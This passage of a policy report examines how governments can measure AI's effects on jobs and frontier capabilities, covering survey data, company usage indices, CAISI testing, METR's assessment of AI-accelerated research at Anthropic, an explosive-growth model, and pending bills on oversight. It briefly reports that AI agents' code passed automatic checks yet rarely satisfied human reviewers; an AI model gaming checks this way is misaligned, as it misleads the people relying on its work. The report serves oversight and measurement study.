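- Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, mainly because of weak hiring. The researchers behind that estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

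The most plausible reading is that firms are hiring fewer young people for office jobs exposed to AI, and that AI is one of the causes. This does not establish which scenario is unfolding, because fewer openings for beginners could be an ordinary adjustment to a new technology or the first stage of a much larger change.

### Can company data fill the gap?

AI companies know how people use their products long before surveys can measure it. The Anthropic Economic Index matches requests to the company's Claude models with O*NET tasks and estimates whether each user is delegating the task or working on it with the model. In the first edition, software development and writing made up about half of all use.

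Brynjolfsson and his coauthors combined the index with ADP's records to compare occupations in a way that no federal survey could have allowed. They found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where AI mostly assists.

Data from a single company describe only its customers. Ramp, which manages business expenses, found that 48 percent of firms in its data were paying for AI in February 2026. The BTOS figure for the same month was 18 percent, even though its question also covered free tools. Coverage can also change between releases. Anthropic's first release included only its consumer app, while later ones added use through other companies' software. Growth in a category could therefore reflect a change in who is in the data.

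Access also depends on companies' goodwill, since a company can stop publishing when the figures become embarrassing or no longer help its business. ADP lets researchers publish occupation-level results but keeps the payroll records private, so outsiders cannot fully check the work.

*Counting AI* proposes a partial solution, an index of the total volume of AI output by industry and region. The major AI providers would report their usage in a common unit, following federal standards and without identifying customers. The index would avoid relying on one firm's customers, but a voluntary one would still depend on the providers' cooperation. Volume is also an imperfect guide to the effect on jobs, because a newer model may produce ten times as much text to complete the same task.

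Company data work best as a supplement to federal statistics. Federal agencies have the complete lists of firms and households needed to correct a skewed sample, and a survey is the only way to find out whether a person without a job wants one.

### Attempts to improve the official figures

The economists' *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* of September 2025 asked the Labor Department to enlarge the CPS sample, which last grew in 2001, to reverse the fall in response rates, and to add questions on AI, including its effect on entry-level work and training. By mid-2026 the sample was still about 60,000 households, and Goldschlag reported that the survey had no questions on AI.

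Doubling the CPS sample would narrow its margins of error by only about 30 percent, because sampling error falls with the square root of sample size. In the example of the young programmers, the margin would shrink from nearly 4 points to nearly 3.

Washington has made several other attempts since 2025:

- **The AI Workforce Research Hub.** The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to create a hub that would lead federal work on AI's labor market effects. GovAI described its launch as pending. Goldschlag's 2026 inventory of federal statistics includes no data from it.
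- **The budget directive.** Congress attached an instruction to the 2026 federal budget for BLS to track AI's effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement", as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) recounts. BLS has since posted its exposure categories, but these alone would not meet the instruction.
- **The senators' letter.** In spring 2026 nine senators from both parties, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, pressed the agencies to act on the directive. They suggested changes to the CPS, to a long-running survey of young people, and to the monthly survey of job openings and turnover. As of June, the new group of young people was due to enter its survey in 2027, with the questionnaire still in design.
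- **Bills in Congress.** GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, which mainly seek better data and more training. They are the AI Workforce Training Act, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the Workforce of the Future Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act. GovAI treats all six as proposals, and doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, as some of them would require.

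Layoff counts would also miss the main change in the ADP data, because young people whom firms never hire do not appear in layoff reports.

The most useful reform may be to add each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already send to the states. Goldschlag and the Foundation for American Innovation both favor this, and Washington state already requires it. Agencies could then see hiring of young programmers across nearly the whole country without depending on ADP. The records would still arrive months late, and employers would have to translate their own job titles into standard codes. The federal government has little direct power over what states collect, but Congress could require the change or pay for it. Goldschlag also suggests taking occupations from federal tax returns instead.

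Any new duty would fall on agencies under strain. The Economic Innovation Group noted in *US statistical agencies deserve support and funding. They also need to reform*, an interview with the economist John Haltiwanger, that most agencies' budgets had been flat or falling in real terms for more than a decade, and that recent cuts had reduced staff to historic lows. Haltiwanger added that fewer people were answering surveys. In August 2025 President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report.

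These problems are a reason to prefer reforms that reuse existing records over new surveys, which need more staff and more people willing to respond. Haltiwanger suggests that agencies could also collect data directly from payroll processors, with employers' consent.

The firing raises a separate concern about Korinek's automatic payments. If an official number could trigger hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, a president would have a strong reason to pressure the people who produce it. Independent series such as ADP's would make interference easier to detect, which is a reason to keep them even if the official data improve.

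## Can the government know what the most advanced AI can do?

The US government can test the AI systems that companies release, and some companies let it test new models before release. No federal agency has a standing right to see how much AI is speeding up a company's own research, a development that Korinek called particularly important in his 2024 list of indicators. A few companies hold the best evidence of this speedup, but they measure it in different ways and decide how much to publish.

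### Exams and work

Many well-known AI benchmarks are exams. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has very hard questions from many academic fields, with answers a computer can check. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent. That model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but in under two years models had gained most of the points that the best model missed in January 2025.

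An exam score is also in the wrong unit for economic policy. The September 2026 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues use a model that turns a path of AI capability into figures for output, wages and unemployment. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. To find out whether the economy is on that path, a government needs to know how much paid work AI can do, which a score of 74 percent on an exam doesn't measure.

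A more useful test would start from real work. For example, its designers would collect tasks that accountants are paid to do, including the disorganized files and vague instructions that come with them. They would time qualified accountants doing these tasks, then give an AI system the same materials and have it work without help. Other accountants would judge the results without knowing whether a person or the AI had produced them. Repeating the test on each new model would show changes in the share of tasks AI can complete and in how long those tasks take people.

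The following example uses invented figures.

| Time a person needs for the task | Share of accountants' hours | Tasks AI completes unaided | Share of hours AI could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Over 4 hours | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| All tasks | 100% | | 54% |

If the next model completed 80 percent of the medium-length tasks, the total would rise from 54 to 69 percent. Neither total is a forecast of job losses, because people still have to find and correct AI's mistakes. The calculation also requires knowing how many hours people spend on each task. O*NET, the Labor Department's list of tasks, rates how often people do each task but does not record the hours.

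METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, already measures software work in a similar way. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. This measure becomes expensive to maintain as models improve, because testing month-long tasks requires people to spend a month on each one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

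AI work is also difficult to grade. In early 2025 METR gave an AI agent real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automatic check but very rarely satisfied a human reviewer. In a related trial, experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Those systems are long out of date, but the results are still a good reason not to rely on automatic grading or on workers' own estimates. METR (2026) therefore treats surveys as a flawed but useful supplement to other evidence. Controlled trials are more reliable but very expensive. Data on everyday use are cheap and plentiful, but they depend on who chooses to use AI and for what.

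### What the government tests now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier AI for the federal government. In June 2025 it replaced the US AI Safety Institute, which had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The department's founding instructions told CAISI to evaluate risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to make voluntary agreements with developers, but gave it no power to compel a company to cooperate.

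The current administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks therefore comes from the companies that sell it.

Some of CAISI's tests cover paid work. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, partly on software engineering, and the American models did better. But the comparison doesn't show how much of a programmer's weekly work any of the models could do. CAISI's founding instructions told it to work with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, but didn't mention the Labor Department or set up a channel to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The planned AI Workforce Research Hub would be in a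 different department from CAISI.

The UK AI Security Institute also concentrates on security and depends on companies' cooperation, but it has published figures closer to what an economist needs, because they show the share of tasks of a known length that successive models can do. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best models completed more than 40 percent of software tasks that take a person about an hour, compared with under 5 percent two years earlier. These figures cover only software work, but CAISI could publish a similar series for several occupations if the Commerce Department widened CAISI's instructions and paid for the tests. It would not need the power to compel companies to cooperate.

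### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Experts disagree about how far AI will speed up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown research center CSET on its July 2025 workshop, notes that some observers expect full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration. Others see AI as one more software tool for researchers. Evidence from three leading companies appeared in October and November 2026.

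The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

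METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, and other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

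METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The finding is therefore strong evidence that progress on measurable tasks has sped up, but weaker evidence that AI research is close to running without people.

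Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further gains. Testing only released models would not have replaced that evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from public models alone could be read as one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress. The faster trend became clear only with scores from internal models.

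OpenAI measured something closer to the accountants' test described above. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the figure for March at 23 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the overall rate could also change because they became better at choosing suitable ones. In September, *Research acceleration* cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

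Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

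The results from the three companies do not necessarily conflict. A lab's agents could complete 46 percent of medium-length tasks while its models improved no faster than before, if the other 54 percent limited the pace of progress. A government therefore cannot use these figures to tell which company is furthest ahead, or whether the differences between them are real. It would need to measure every company with the same tasks and the same index, and include unreleased models.

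### Korinek's model of automated research

Korinek has studied what might follow if AI research became fully automated. Before joining Anthropic, he and three other economists wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), about the conditions under which growth would keep getting faster instead of settling at a steady rate.

A simpler equation shows the basic idea. Let *A* be AI's capability, and suppose that

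d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*p*

where *c* is a constant and *p* measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. If *p* is below 1, each advance is harder to build on than the last and the growth rate falls toward zero. If *p* equals 1, growth is steady. If *p* is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and *A* becomes infinite after 1/(*g*(*p* − 1)) years, where *g* is the initial growth rate. With initial growth of 50 percent a year, that takes 4 years if *p* is 1.5 but 20 years if *p* is 1.1. Economists call this a singularity. Since nothing real becomes infinite, it means only that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

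The full model has several such loops. AI can improve both algorithms and chips, and the extra output pays for more chips and more research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13 percent of tasks in every sector. At 8 percent, the economy's steady growth rate doubles. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. A government watching for explosive growth should therefore monitor chip design especially closely, even though the field employs few people.

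In an interview for *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026), Korinek said that full automation of AI research might bring a growth explosion "within as little as three years". Cole doesn't say what else would have to happen for it to come that soon. The paper's abstract and the column both give six years, for a simulation in which AI does all software research and a small share of other work (5 percent in the abstract). Both periods start at full automation, which has not happened.

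The six-year simulation also ignores bottlenecks. It assumes that abundant output from automated tasks can make up for slow growth in the tasks that only people can do. This corresponds to setting σ to 1 in the equation Korinek and Suh used, but they set it below 1 because tasks usually depend on one another. Davidson and his coauthors consider bottlenecks important, but they find that growth could become explosive despite them if AI took over new tasks fast enough. The speed of automation is therefore as important to track as its current level.

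According to the column, the outcome depends on three quantities that can be observed: workers' share of income, the returns to research effort and the share of tasks that AI performs. Official statistics cover workers' share of income. The economists based their figures for the returns to research effort on studies from 2020 and 2024, which predate the acceleration that METR found. Up-to-date figures for the leading companies would have to come from the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

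### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would give the government more access. As of 4 December 2026, none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so officials would see it before the public did. But if approval is required only at release, officials could learn too late that research has sped up, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

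The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would bring the government closest to the missing evidence by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if it passed in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028, about six months before AGI arrives in Korinek's aggressive scenario.

Safety is the main purpose of all three. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities could also record how many work tasks a model completes and pass the results to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but Congress would have to make that part of their job.

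### Secrecy, cost and company influence

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious objection to publication but a weaker one to government access. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics already hold confidential business records and publish only totals. A regulator could likewise keep the details of training methods secret and publish a common index. Leaks would still be a risk, and the public would have to trust the regulator's judgment, much as it now has to trust METR's. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

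The cost of testing looks manageable. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so two such reviews a year at each of four companies would need four or five full-time staff. Work-task tests would cost more. If three professionals each did 2,000 tasks averaging four hours, at $60 an hour, their time would cost about $1.4 million, not counting graders or computing power. That is small compared with the payments the tests might help the government time, but the tests would need to be renewed regularly as models improved.

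Stopping companies from shaping the measures would be harder. Anthropic alone decided what METR had to redact. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined.

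Companies can also present their own figures favorably. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

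METR revealed these problems using access that Anthropic gave voluntarily, so voluntary access is worth having even without a law. But another company could refuse access, and Anthropic could withdraw it. A legal right of access would fix this, provided that the government also chose the tests and kept some tasks secret so that companies could not train their models on them.
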